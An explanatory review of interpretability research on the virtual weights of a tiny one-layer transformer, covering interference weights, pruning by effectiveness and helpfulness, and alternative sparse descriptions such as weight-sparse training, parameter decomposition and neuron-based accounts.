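The fragments appear because a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens is too small to include most Chinese characters, so the model has to write them in pieces. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes, uses three bytes for a common Chinese character. In hexadecimal, 安 is E5 AE 89 and 家 is E5 AE B6. Two of the tokens with large weights are the byte pairs E5 AE and E4 BB, each of which begins 64 different characters. The feature's strongest negative weights also make sense, because they lower the logits of Latin-alphabet tokens such as "European" and "fran".

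These large positive weights are also quite helpful, and sorting or filtering hardly changes the list. The top tokens after sorting are still the first bytes of Chinese characters, now including the single bytes E5, E6 and E7. Each of those bytes begins 4,096 characters instead of 64, which may make it a more likely next token and so raise its score.

The large weights describe this feature correctly, so the "IN" example is not a reason to distrust every large weight. The Hebrew feature that Bricken and colleagues described in 2023 had the same pattern, with the relevant tokens well separated from the rest. Turner and colleagues point out that popular methods such as the logit lens depend on weights like these. The logit lens multiplies an internal vector by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens with the highest scores, so it would be of little use if the largest weights were usually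 noise.

The effectiveness ranking is less reliable for negative weights, because the estimate tends to understate the effect of strong negative weights into unlikely tokens. For example, the weight that suppresses "European" may rank low because it suppresses that token so effectively.

### Feature 3013: French endings and Arabic script

Feature 3013 responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest raw weights to the logits are to tokens in Arabic script. Someone who saw only those weights might label it an Arabic feature, or conclude that the model expects Arabic to follow French. The measurements show that these connections are ineffective and harmful.

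Training had little chance to correct these weights. Arabic script must have been rare in documents labelled as English or code, and a French word ending would almost never come just before it. The gradient of the loss for a weight into a token's logit depends on the gap between that token's predicted probability and how often it actually comes next. When an Arabic token has almost no predicted probability and does not appear, that gap is close to zero, so gradient descent hardly changes the weight, however large it is.

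That explains why large stray weights can persist, but not how they became large. They may be a by-product of fitting other, more common connections through the same 256 dimensions. The toy-model work of Olah and colleagues supports this idea, since some weights between features that never occurred together grew very large, although those weights were negative. Some of the Arabic weights may also be left over from their random initial values.

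Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list. Most of the weights near the top are helpful, but the feature's most harmful weights are mixed in throughout the upper range. This can happen because effectiveness does not depend on which token came next.

For example, the feature could have equal weights to "de" and "la", and the model could give both tokens the same probability. The ranking would then place the two weights side by side, even if "la" followed so rarely that its weight was harmful.

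The mixture of languages may be part of the cause, since a weight that suits French may not suit Spanish. The narrow residual stream or ending training early probably contributed too, because a weight into a logit would not end up harmful on average if training could set that weight freely.

Helpful and harmful weights overlap in effectiveness in feature 3013, much as real and stray weights overlapped in size in the harder of the two toy networks. A researcher who wants to know what this feature usefully predicts therefore has to measure helpfulness too, which is feasible for weights into logits.

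### Feature 1254: newlines in code

The fourth example looks at weights into a feature. Turner and colleagues found that weights into features and attention scores are generally less effective and less helpful than weights into logits. Their raw size can be misleading in the same way.

Feature 1254 activates strongly only on newline tokens and weakly on some other whitespace tokens. Its 50 strongest activations all occur inside repeated declaration blocks, where a program lists the members of a class or similar structure one after another. Such lists are common in Java, TypeScript and C#. The feature's outgoing weights make sense, since they predict more newlines and other whitespace.

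The direct weights into the feature seem to contradict this description. The largest positive weights come from positions in the text. The newline token, on which the feature is most active, has only a weak positive weight, far down the list, and other whitespace tokens have the strongest negative weights. Judged by size alone, the weights would suggest that the feature responds to how far into the text a token is, and that whitespace generally turns it off.

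To find out what really activates the feature, the researchers considered everything that feeds into it. Apart from a constant bias, its input has four parts:

- the current token, through the direct path
- the current position, through the direct path
- the positions that the heads attend to
- the tokens that the heads attend to

They first compared the two inputs from positions at every position in 271 stretches of text: the 31 with the feature's largest activations, 120 others where the feature was active, and 120 chosen at random. When the direct input rises by one unit, the input through attention falls by about one unit on average (slope −0.993, r² = 0.912), so the two nearly cancel and their sum stays roughly constant. Even at its largest, the sum is only about 30% of the input needed to activate the feature, counting both its JumpReLU threshold and its bias.

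The researchers saw this cancellation only when they added up the contributions on real text. A list of single weights would not have shown it, because the direct weights and the attention weights belong to different families, and the input through attention combines many positions and four heads.

Ranking the direct weights by effectiveness or helpfulness is more informative. The newline and whitespace tokens, with negative weights, are then at the top, and the positions drop. Frequency is probably part of the reason, since effectiveness tends to be higher for common sources. Each position occurs only once in 1,024 tokens, while newlines and indents recur throughout program code. Cancellation does not explain the drop, because removing one direct position weight would leave the opposing input through attention in place.

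With the positions ruled out, the signal that activates the feature must come from the tokens that the heads attend to. In code, newlines and other whitespace tokens attend to similar tokens, including "public" and ");", and receive similar amounts of input through attention. Attention therefore detects the right kind of code but does not distinguish a newline from an indent, which the direct weights do.

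The following invented numbers illustrate how the circuit works. They leave out the small input from positions, and the feature becomes active when its total input exceeds 3.

| Current token | Direct weight | Input through attention | Total | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| newline in a declaration block | 0.2 | 4 | 4.2 | active |
| indent in a declaration block | −3 | 4 | 1 | off |
| newline in ordinary prose | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | off |

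The feature activates on a newline if it receives more than 2.8 units of input through attention, and on an indent if it receives more than 6. Because of the negative weight, only an unusually strong signal can activate it on an indent. Without that weight, the indent's total would be 4, and the feature would be active there too. It would then raise the probability of a newline straight after an indent, where a keyword such as "public" is more likely.

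These negative weights ranked among the strongest by raw size, but the position weights drew attention away from them, and the list didn't show which of the two mattered. Counterfactual scoring gives the −3 in the table a nonzero score for keeping the feature off. Gradient-based scoring, ERA and TWERA would all give it zero, so a researcher who used one of them could easily have missed these negative weights.

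### How to use the measurements

A large raw weight is a reason to examine a connection, but it doesn't show that the connection has a purpose. Before interpreting the weight, a researcher should check its effectiveness. If that is very low, the weight probably does little on ordinary text, however plausible an explanation for it seems. The researcher should then check the helpfulness of the remaining weights, because an effective weight can still be harmful. This check is practical for every weight into the logits, but only for the most promising weights into features or attention scores. For those, it is also worth adding up the inputs from different paths, since they may cancel.

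The Chinese feature's original list would have passed these checks almost unchanged, so sorting it was unnecessary, but confirming that required the measurements.

Turner and colleagues picked all four examples to illustrate different relationships between size, effectiveness and helpfulness, so the examples do not show how often raw size is misleading. They also provide a separate gallery of 21 features, including the three described here, to give "a loose sense for how well filtering works". Those 21 are about 0.5% of the transcoder's 4,096 features.

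## How much of the whole model can be removed

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports measurements that cover the whole model, first on weights sampled from all six families and then on models from which the researchers had removed millions of weights.

### Helpful and harmful weights at every level of effectiveness

The sample of 1,111 weights is spread evenly over the logarithm of the effectiveness ranking, so it includes about as many weights from ranks 1,000 to 10,000 as from ranks 10 million to 100 million. An ordinary random sample of that size would probably contain none of the 100,000 most effective weights.

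The pattern is the same in all six families. The least effective weights have almost no effect on the loss. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights are mixed and cannot be separated by effectiveness. At the top, every sampled weight is helpful. The most effective helpful weight in each family is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

Raw size separates the two groups less well. In some families the largest helpful weights are clearly larger than any harmful weight, but in others they are not.

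Turner and colleagues offer an explanation for why few of the most effective weights are harmful. Training to lower the loss puts strong pressure on the model's most consequential weights to be right, and little pressure on weights that barely affect the output. In the formula for helpfulness, a very effective weight has a large KL divergence, so it can be harmful only if the slope of the loss is steep enough to outweigh that. Gradient descent responds most strongly to steep slopes. It cannot change one virtual weight alone, because many virtual weights share the same parameters, but a steep slope also has more influence on how those parameters are updated.

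The sample has no harmful weights near the top of any family's ranking, but a single unit can have them near the top of its own. Feature 3013 does, for example, though these weights may fall in the middle of the ranking for the whole Features→Logits family, where harmful weights are mixed with others. The sample also averages only 185 weights per family, most of them not near the top, so it could have missed a few harmful ones there.

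### Removing weights in bulk

The researchers next removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had not used for scoring. The last column of the table compares the increase in loss with the 4.94 nats by which the intact model beats uniform guessing.

| Share of weights kept | Number kept | Compared with the transformer's parameters | Rise in loss (nats) | Share of the 4.94 nats |
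|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 63 times | 0.000146 | 0.003% |
| 30% | 99 million | 34 times | 0.0107 | 0.2% |
| 15% | 50 million | 17 times | 0.0702 | 1.4% |

The loss is small even at 15% density, the last row of the table. The model there predicts about as well as one choosing among 31.5 equally likely tokens, compared with 29 for the intact model. At 1% density, the model has 3.3 million virtual weights, slightly more than the transformer has parameters, and its predictions are much worse.

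The loss rises much faster as more weights are removed. The first 149 million removals raise it by 0.000146 nats, the next 83 million by about 0.0106, and the next 50 million by about 0.06. On average, removing a weight in the third group raises the loss more than a thousand times as much as removing one in the first.

Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage at every density. Le Cun and colleagues found the same for ordinary parameters in 1990, when choosing which to delete by a second-derivative score worked clearly better than choosing by size. Random deletion did too badly to plot on the same scale. In large language models, pruning by size may be no better than pruning at random. Zimmer, Roux and colleagues attribute this in *SparseSwaps* (2025) to systematic outliers in the activations and to a few extremely important weights. A small weight can matter a lot if its input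 is very large.

Choosing weights by effectiveness also worked much better than choosing them by size within each family of weights, except for the negative weights from features to logits. A likely reason is that effectiveness understates strong negative contributions to unlikely tokens. The error grows when several such weights act together.

Suppose ten active features each lower the logit of the same token by 0.8, leaving the token with a probability of 0.00001. In this context, each feature's weight to the token scores 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ nats, for a total of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Removing one weight raises the token's probability to only about 0.00002, but removing all ten raises it to about 0.03. The KL divergence is then 0.029 nats, roughly 900 times the sum of the scores. Ranking weights by size avoids this problem because it ignores the token's probability.

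The table may also overstate how well the pruned models perform. If they kept the correction for the transcoder's error, they kept part of the MLP's computation no matter how few weights remained.

### Why the single scores do not add up

The pruning thresholds allow a rough check on whether the effects of removing weights individually sum to the effect of removing them together. Going from 30% to 15% density removes about 50 million weights. Each has an effectiveness of at most 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats, but removing them together raised the loss by an average of 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ nats per weight.

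The effectiveness scores of all 282 million weights removed at 15% density also add up to less than the measured rise in loss. Given the thresholds at 55%, 30% and 15% density, the scores sum to at most 0.052 nats, while the loss rose by 0.070. The true sum is probably much lower, because most weights score well below the upper limit of their group. If the scores within each group are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the sum is about 0.02 nats, less than a third of the measured rise.

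Weights that push in the same direction, like the ten in the example, would produce this kind of shortfall, but such interactions are probably not the whole explanation. Effectiveness estimates the KL divergence, not the loss, and the estimate is rough for QK weights.

The numbers agree better for the model as a whole. The effectiveness scores of all positive weights add up to 3.62 nats and those of all negative weights to 1.59, for a total of 5.21. This is close to the 4.94 nats that the model gains over guessing, but it does not mean the scores are additive. The total can be about right even when the sums for particular groups are wrong by a factor of three, as seems to happen among the less effective weights.

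### How many weights are helpful

Ranking the weights by helpfulness instead might allow more pruning. Turner and colleagues used their random sample of 7,765 weights to estimate how much could be pruned this way.

In this sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive average helpfulness, 12.7% were dead (they had no measured effect on the loss), and the remaining weights, about 40%, had negative average helpfulness. The dead share is larger than the 4.8% of all weights with zero effectiveness, perhaps because rounding erased some very small changes in the loss.

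If the sample is representative, about 158 million weights in the full model have a positive average, which is 55 times the number of parameters in the transformer. Many of these averages are too close to zero to be reliable, but tens of percent remained when the researchers counted only the weights whose confidence interval lay above zero.

That is more than we would expect from effectiveness alone. By the earlier estimate, a billion tokens can usually confirm that a weight is helpful only if its effectiveness is at least 8 × 10⁻⁹ nats, assuming the model predicts the target token at the right rate. Only 15% of the weights reach even a tenth of that. Many of the significantly helpful weights must therefore test as helpful because of the slope of the loss. They push the predictions in the right direction, but the loss would be lower still if they were larger. The narrow residual stream or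 the short training run could have kept them small.

Turner and colleagues infer from the sample that a better score would not help much. Helpfulness is the most direct measure of how useful a single weight is. If pruning must never remove a helpful weight, even a perfect ranking has to keep tens of percent of the model. Pruning by effectiveness already reaches a similar density before the loss worsens, so a better score has little room to improve on it.

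The share of helpful weights is a minimum for how much of the model must be kept only if every helpful weight has to stay, however little it helps. The pruning results show that many can go with little effect on performance. A model that keeps 15% of its weights must have had at least two thirds of those with a positive average removed, about 108 million weights, yet its loss rose by only 0.07 nats. Most of those weights barely helped, and pruning also removed harmful weights, which offset some of the damage.

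Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this is much stricter than many uses of pruning. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), for instance, describes a pruning method that isolates the small circuit a model uses for one simple task, such as choosing between two possible completions. Such a circuit can leave out everything the model needs only for other tasks.

### Where most of the benefit lies

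A looser standard is to keep enough weights to preserve most of the total benefit. Turner and colleagues ranked the sampled weights by helpfulness and added up the positive values, much as Olah and colleagues had done with single-weight effects in their toy model. The top 2.43% of the sample accounted for 90% of the sum, and the top 13.6% for 99%.

| What pruning must preserve | Share of weights kept | Number in the full model | Compared with the transformer's parameters |
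|---|---|---|---|
| every weight with a positive average | 47.6% | 158 million | 55 times |
| 99% of summed positive helpfulness | 13.6% | 45 million | 16 times |
| 90% of summed positive helpfulness | 2.43% | 8 million | 2.8 times |

The strict standard treats a weight that lowers the loss by a billionth of a nat as just as necessary as one that lowers it by a thousandth. The looser standards count each weight according to its benefit, but they assume that these benefits can be added together.

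The sample's positive values add up to 1.44 × 10⁻⁴ nats, which scales up to about 6.1 nats for all 331 million weights. Giving up 10% of that total would raise the loss by about 0.61 nats, almost nine times the 0.07 nats measured when pruning to 15% density by effectiveness. Giving up 1% would raise it by about 0.06 nats, close to the measured figure. So at that density, ranking by helpfulness may not let one remove many more weights than ranking by effectiveness.

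This calculation leaves out the harmful weights, which pruning would also remove. Their values add up to 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ nats in the sample, or about 0.48 nats in the full model. If the effects simply add, keeping only the top 2.43% of weights would raise the loss by about 0.14 nats, and keeping the top 13.6% would lower it by about 0.42 nats.

Those two figures are unreliable as forecasts. Measurement noise inflates both the positive and the negative sum, because it gives weights with no real effect a small positive or negative value. More importantly, two weights can each be harmful alone but useful together, as in the earlier example. Removing the weights and measuring the loss would check the figures, at least in the families that point at the logits, where a full helpfulness ranking is feasible.

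The sample may also understate how concentrated the benefit is. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, showed that when a few extreme values dominate a total, samples tend to understate the share held by its largest members. In one simulated population, the top 1% held 66% of the total, but the average estimate of that share was 41% from samples of 1,000 and 49% from samples of 10,000. If helpfulness is distributed similarly, the true densities for the 90% and 99% standards are probably lower than the estimates.

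The size of this bias depends on how extreme the largest values are, and one comparison suggests it is modest here. The average helpfulness in the sample, counting harmful weights as negative, is 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ nats. The average effectiveness across every weight in the model is 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. The two averages need not be equal, but the sample's average would probably have been much lower if the sample had missed most of the important weights.

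Turner and colleagues find the possibility of a density around 2% intriguing. It would leave about 6.6 million weights, a little more than twice the transformer's parameter count. If most of those weights were readable, the result would come closer than anything before it to what they call an "upstairs" model, the larger imagined network that superposition compresses into the real one.

### Choosing which weights to remove together

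Even an exact ranking by helpfulness would judge each weight as if all the others were staying. Pruning researchers have shown that this can lead to the wrong choice. Zimmer and colleagues give an example with four weights that contribute to one output. Two of them, contributing +10 and −1, have already been removed, so the output is wrong by 9 and the squared error is 81. The other two contribute +9 and −9. The task is to restore one of the removed weights and remove one of the others instead.

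Considered separately, the best weight to restore is the +10, which leaves an error of 1, and the best weight to remove is the −9, which reduces the error to 0. But doing both leaves −1 and −9 missing, which raises the squared error to 100. The best swap restores the −1 and removes the −9, which reduces the squared error to 1.

Their method makes such swaps within each layer of a language model, starting from the weights selected by an existing method called Wanda. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by a measure of how large its input is. Like effectiveness, this score ignores interactions between weights. *Don't Be Greedy, Just Relax! Pruning LLMs via Frank-Wolfe* (2025) raises the same objection to Wanda and two other leading methods. Swapping reduced the error in a layer's output by as much as 60%. However, when pruning had done little damage, reducing the errors within layers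 did not always improve the model's predictions.

Choosing weights jointly may matter most when very few can stay. Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022), in *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits with 94% accuracy. When they removed half the weights, the method of choosing them made no difference. When they removed 98%, the network kept 66.6% accuracy if they chose the weights jointly, 34.6% if they used a second-derivative score, and 32.3% if they chose by size. In a larger image classifier with 60% of its weights removed, however, the joint choice did slightly worse than the second-derivative score.

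The closest test on virtual weights comes from Arora and colleagues, who removed weights from a toy network using a learned ranking and brought its loss below that of the intact network. At each training step, their method picks a random number of weights to keep, partly switches off the rest, and adjusts all the scores to improve the network's output. A weight's score therefore reflects how useful it is alongside the other weights that remain. The resulting ranking also sorted the interference weights by how helpful they were, while the other methods in the comparison handled these weights poorly.

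No comparable result exists for the tiny transformer. The toy network has only 16,384 virtual weights, and its correct connections are sparse by design, so what worked there may not work on the transformer. Learning a ranking for the transformer still looks feasible, because it would need 331 million scores, about as many as a small language model has parameters. The experiment would directly test the suspicion that no scoring scheme will do much better than effectiveness.

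### Whether the model is still dense

Turner and colleagues conclude that the model is still dense in this basis, meaning that too many virtual weights matter when the units are tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits. Their figures support this under all three standards. Even the loosest standard leaves about 8 million weights to interpret in a one-layer model.

If pruning removed the same proportion of weights everywhere, each transcoder feature would keep about 100 of its 4,096 weights to possible next tokens at 2.43% density, and about 614 at 15%. The real numbers would probably be higher, since these weights tend to be more effective than the rest. A person could read a list of 100 tokens, but there are 4,096 features, and the attention heads have far more virtual weights than the features do.

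Turner and colleagues call the comparison with the transformer's 2.9 million parameters crude, and it is less informative about readability. Eight million readable connections could describe the model better than 2.9 million unreadable numbers, but counting the surviving weights does not show how readable they are.

The claim that a better score would achieve little is well supported at around 15% density, where the summed helpfulness roughly matches the measured harm from pruning. The support is much weaker at around 2%. Errors in the effectiveness ranking matter more when fewer weights remain, so the ranking may be far from the best possible there, and a method that accounts for interactions could find a better set of weights to keep.

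Turner and colleagues suspect that the model looks dense because of the choice of units, since the same model can be dense in one basis and sparse in another. For instance, many weights from tokens that end words to tokens that begin them might reduce to a few connections between groups of tokens. The pruning results are compatible with this explanation, but they would look the same if the model relied on many small connections in any units. Only finding a basis that needs fewer weights for the same loss could show that the choice of units is responsible.

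## Other ways to get a sparse description of a network

If the virtual weight model is dense because of the choice of units, a description in better units should need fewer weights. Turner and colleagues suggest that the model's computation might look simpler in terms of languages or parts of speech than in terms of single tokens.

### How grouping tokens can shrink a table

Take four tokens, the English "the" and "house" and the French "la" and "maison". Suppose that the direct connections between them follow two invented rules:

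- A token raises the logits of tokens in its own language by 2 and lowers those of the other language by 2.
- A token raises the logits of the other part of speech by 1 and lowers those of its own by 1.

Adding the two effects gives the table of virtual weights:

| | to "the" | to "house" | to "la" | to "maison" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from "the" | 1 | 3 | −3 | −1 |
| from "house" | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
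| from "la" | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| from "maison" | −1 | −3 | 3 | 1 |

All 16 weights are non-zero. Now give every token two scores, one for language (1 for English, −1 for French) and one for part of speech (1 for an article, −1 for a noun). Each weight is then

weight = 2 × (source language × target language) − (source part of speech × target part of speech)

In these units there are only two connections, with strengths 2 and −1. The reduction in size grows with the vocabulary. With 1,000 tokens of each kind, the table has 16 million weights, while the grouped version still has two connections, plus 8,000 scores that assign tokens to groups.

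Pruning would not find this shorter description. Each of the 16 million weights carries part of a useful rule, so a large share could test as slightly helpful, as they do in the tiny model. Removing the least effective ones would still leave millions.

Grouping can also change which weights count as interference. The masculine article "le" never comes directly before the feminine noun "maison", but the two rules give that pair a weight of 3. The weight is harmful when judged alone, but as part of the rules it is the result of a missing exception for gender. Some harmful weights in the tiny model could be of this kind. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harder to explain this way, because a rule for a whole group would give its members similar weights, not single out "utions".

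Nobody has yet shown that the tiny model's tokens fall into such groups. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* describes an earlier search for better units. The search started from parameters that can change without affecting what a network does. For example, if two internal numbers always rise and fall together, weight can move from one to the other without changing the output. That work led to the "local interaction basis", a set of units intended to leave out features and interactions that do not matter to the computation.

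### Training with most weights at zero

Another approach is to make the network sparse during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each matrix to zero, including in the embeddings. They gradually reduced the number of non-zero weights, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point where a part of the network reads or writes.

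Having each unit read from and write to only a few numbers in the residual stream reduces interference directly, because the virtual weight between two units can be nonzero only if one writes to a number that the other reads. Suppose the stream has 1,000 numbers, and each unit writes to three and reads from three, chosen at random. For about 99% of pairs, the first unit writes to none of the numbers the second reads, so the virtual weight is exactly zero. In the tiny model, by contrast, almost any two units overlap a little.

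Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at a set level when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average value. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in dense models with a similar training loss.

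The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it makes the matching quote mark more likely. The two neurons and the two attention channels involved have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a complete account of them would have to explain another 32.

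A second circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a bracket signal over the text so far, and the average gets weaker as the text gets longer. The researchers therefore predicted that the full model would close long nested lists wrongly. The full model does make this mistake, and so do dense models of similar ability.

Gao describes the circuits as global because they do not depend on a particular prompt, but each covers only one task. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* uses an automated pipeline of language models to address the harder question of whether single weights make sense across the full training distribution. This matters because a component can do different things on different kinds of text.

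At a fixed size, making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but a less capable model, with a higher loss. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They consider sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best dense models.

A weight-sparse model also doesn't explain a dense model that already exists. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model next to a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's before every attention and MLP layer. They trained the pair to keep making the dense model's predictions when the computation switches from one model to the other partway through. The results are preliminary.

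*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a method of further training that works on existing models with up to 7 billion parameters. The method cut the attention connections between tokens to about 0.4% of the original number without raising the loss. This makes it easier to trace which words affect which in a given text, but it does not by itself make the tables of virtual weights sparser.

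### When a small circuit is the wrong one

Drori, supervised by Turner and Wu, repeated the weight-sparse experiments on a model trained on simple English stories. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* confirms that sparse models usually have smaller circuits and that these circuits look readable, but it also gives evidence that the circuits can misrepresent the model.

In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that would do a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a prompt with a man's name and "when" after one with a woman's name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. The model had no reason to have learned the nonsense task, so the search can build a mechanism that the model doesn't already have.

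Another test used sentences with two names, where the model has to choose the pronoun that matches the first. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which one name was male and the other female. A circuit can solve all of these by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name, and the search often found a circuit that failed completely when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on same-gender sentences, so it must have been using a different method.

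Some circuits also worked differently from the original even when they used the same parts. One attention head attended mainly to the name in the full model but spread its attention evenly in the pruned version. The pruned version still gave the right answer because the search had kept only value channels that respond to names.

Normalization made the problem worse. Pruning shrinks the signal that reaches the final normalization step, which scales it back up, so a few nodes can have as large an effect as many. When Drori fixed the normalization scale at its value in the full model, reaching a given loss took much larger circuits.

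These results are evidence against the search method, not against weight-sparse training. They also don't directly refute the OpenAI circuits, because Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task.

The bulk pruning of the tiny model is less exposed to this problem because it ranks weights by a fixed score, is tested on every prediction in ordinary text, and has no normalization to exploit. A learned ranking of the virtual weights could more easily create a new mechanism, so it would need checks like Drori's.

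### Switching virtual weights off during training

Drori's *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* targets the virtual weights themselves. The method trains sparse features for every MLP and attention layer of an existing model, and gives each virtual weight between two features a switch that is either 0 or 1. Leaving aside biases, the input to a feature is then

Σ (switch × virtual weight × activation of the source feature)

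A penalty on the number of switches left on pushes training to turn most of them off. The features must also reconstruct the original model's activations in the usual way, with no switches, and another term keeps the versions with and without switches close. Without these constraints, the sparse version might learn a different way of producing the right activations.

A weight between two features that never fire together contributes nothing useful, so the penalty removes it. The penalty can keep a negative weight that silences a feature when it should be silent, although ERA and TWERA would score that weight at zero if it always succeeded. The features train together with the switches, so they can also adapt to having few connections. The features of the tiny model's transcoder were under no such pressure.

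Drori tried this on Pythia-70M, an open six-layer model. The reconstruction improved with more connections but stayed poor, partly because many features stopped activating during training. That also happened with ordinary training, so the switches were probably not the main cause.

The connections that survived often made sense, but there were too many of them. One feature that responds to capitalised words after "of" kept connections from 169 earlier features, most of which respond to "of" in different contexts. A single "of" unit could have replaced them. As in the invented table of English and French, the number of weights depends on how finely the units divide the text. Drori expects clear gains in readability only when a feature has fewer than about 20 connections.

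The method takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it doesn't simplify the QK weights, the largest family in the tiny model. It also needs a switch for every pair of features. To save memory, Drori suggests using statistics on which features occur together to choose perhaps 1,000 candidate sources per feature. That shortlist could leave out strong inhibitors that training might have kept.

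### Decomposing the parameters

Parameter decomposition looks for units in the weights instead of the activations. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, the first of these methods, writes a network's whole list of parameters as a sum of components. It looks for components that are simple, and for a sum in which any one input needs only a few of them. But each component is as large as the network, which makes the method expensive. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition splits single matrices into smaller pieces:

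W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far its input points along v and writes that amount along u. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that overlap in superposition.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and their collaborators introduced a stricter version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It works as follows:

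1. On each token, a second network gives every piece an importance between 0 and 1.
2. Training rewards low importance, so that as few pieces as possible count as necessary.
3. It must be possible to remove the unimportant pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, with little change in the model's output. VPD tests random combinations, as the stochastic method does, and also searches for the combination that does the most damage.

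The third step means that VPD has to treat two pieces that cancel each other as important, because removing only one would change the output. Measuring the helpfulness of single weights gives the same result, which Arora and colleagues regard as a fault. Goodfire's researchers want this result because they hope to combine explanations of separate inputs into an account of the whole network. If a piece is unimportant on one sentence but needed on another, the combined account has to include it without disrupting the output on the first.

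VPD split a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 pieces, leaving out the embedding and unembedding. About 10,000 of the pieces ended up in use, and an average of 205 were important on each token. Keeping only the pieces with non-zero importance raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94 nats.

One example shows how much the strict test matters. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the pieces behind this prediction twice, once with the adversarial test and once without it. They then measured the probability of "her" with only those pieces in place, and again after an adversary had restored some of the others to do as much damage as possible:

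| Pieces kept | Probability of "her" with only these pieces | Probability after the adversary's changes |
|---|---|---|
| 150, found with the adversarial test | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| 6, found without it | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |

The six pieces give a coherent but incomplete explanation. One path carries the fact that the princess is female, and another leads from "lost" to an object pronoun. The pieces leave out whatever suppresses other continuations, and they predict "her" more confidently than the model does. Drori's small circuits raise the same concern about incompleteness.

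VPD also seems to avoid splitting one unit into many. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces over an eightfold range, the number in use stayed about the same, whereas larger transcoders kept adding features. One can also edit a piece in the real model, unlike a single virtual weight. The researchers changed the direction in which one piece writes to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces, although conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects.

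Turner and colleagues point out, however, that multiplying the pieces of successive layers together gives virtual weights with similar interference. If one piece writes to the residual stream along u and a later one reads along v, their virtual weight is the dot product v · u. The stream in this model has 768 dimensions and thousands of pieces share it, so many of these products will be non-zero whether or not the connection is useful.

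The VPD results contain a likely example. One piece in an attention layer responds strongly to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually has little effect on the output unless the verb follows a word such as "it" or "there". Its importance score identifies the cases with little effect token by token, whereas helpfulness averages a connection's effect over all text.

Interference also complicates the adversarial test. An adversary can combine many small stray effects from unused pieces until they change the output. Requiring a decomposition to withstand every such attack might therefore rule out pieces that describe the network well. Goodfire's researchers do not know how much robustness to require. Their decomposition holds up moderately well against 20 steps of adversarial search, with a KL divergence of 0.83 nats from the original model, but after 320 steps the divergence is 40 nats.

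### Going back to neurons

More recently, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, has proposed as a working hypothesis that researchers never needed to replace the neurons. Each neuron has two "poles", one for positive activations and one for negative. Based on preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata says these numbers depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

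On this view, a neuron that looks like an arbitrary mixture usually began with one concept and extended to related ones. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The evidence from vision models is more controlled. When Cammarata modernised the architecture of InceptionV1 without changing its size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, whereas superposition would predict neurons that combine unrelated things.

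Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected blocks raised the loss by 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and found that most neurons have a single role or one that matters far more than the others.

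Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested whether it predicted the neuron's behaviour. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also use the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

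That sparsity figure comes from one model. Across 23 open models, inneratom-ai found that larger models need more neurons on each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest, so a full explanation of a single prediction gets longer as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to understand.

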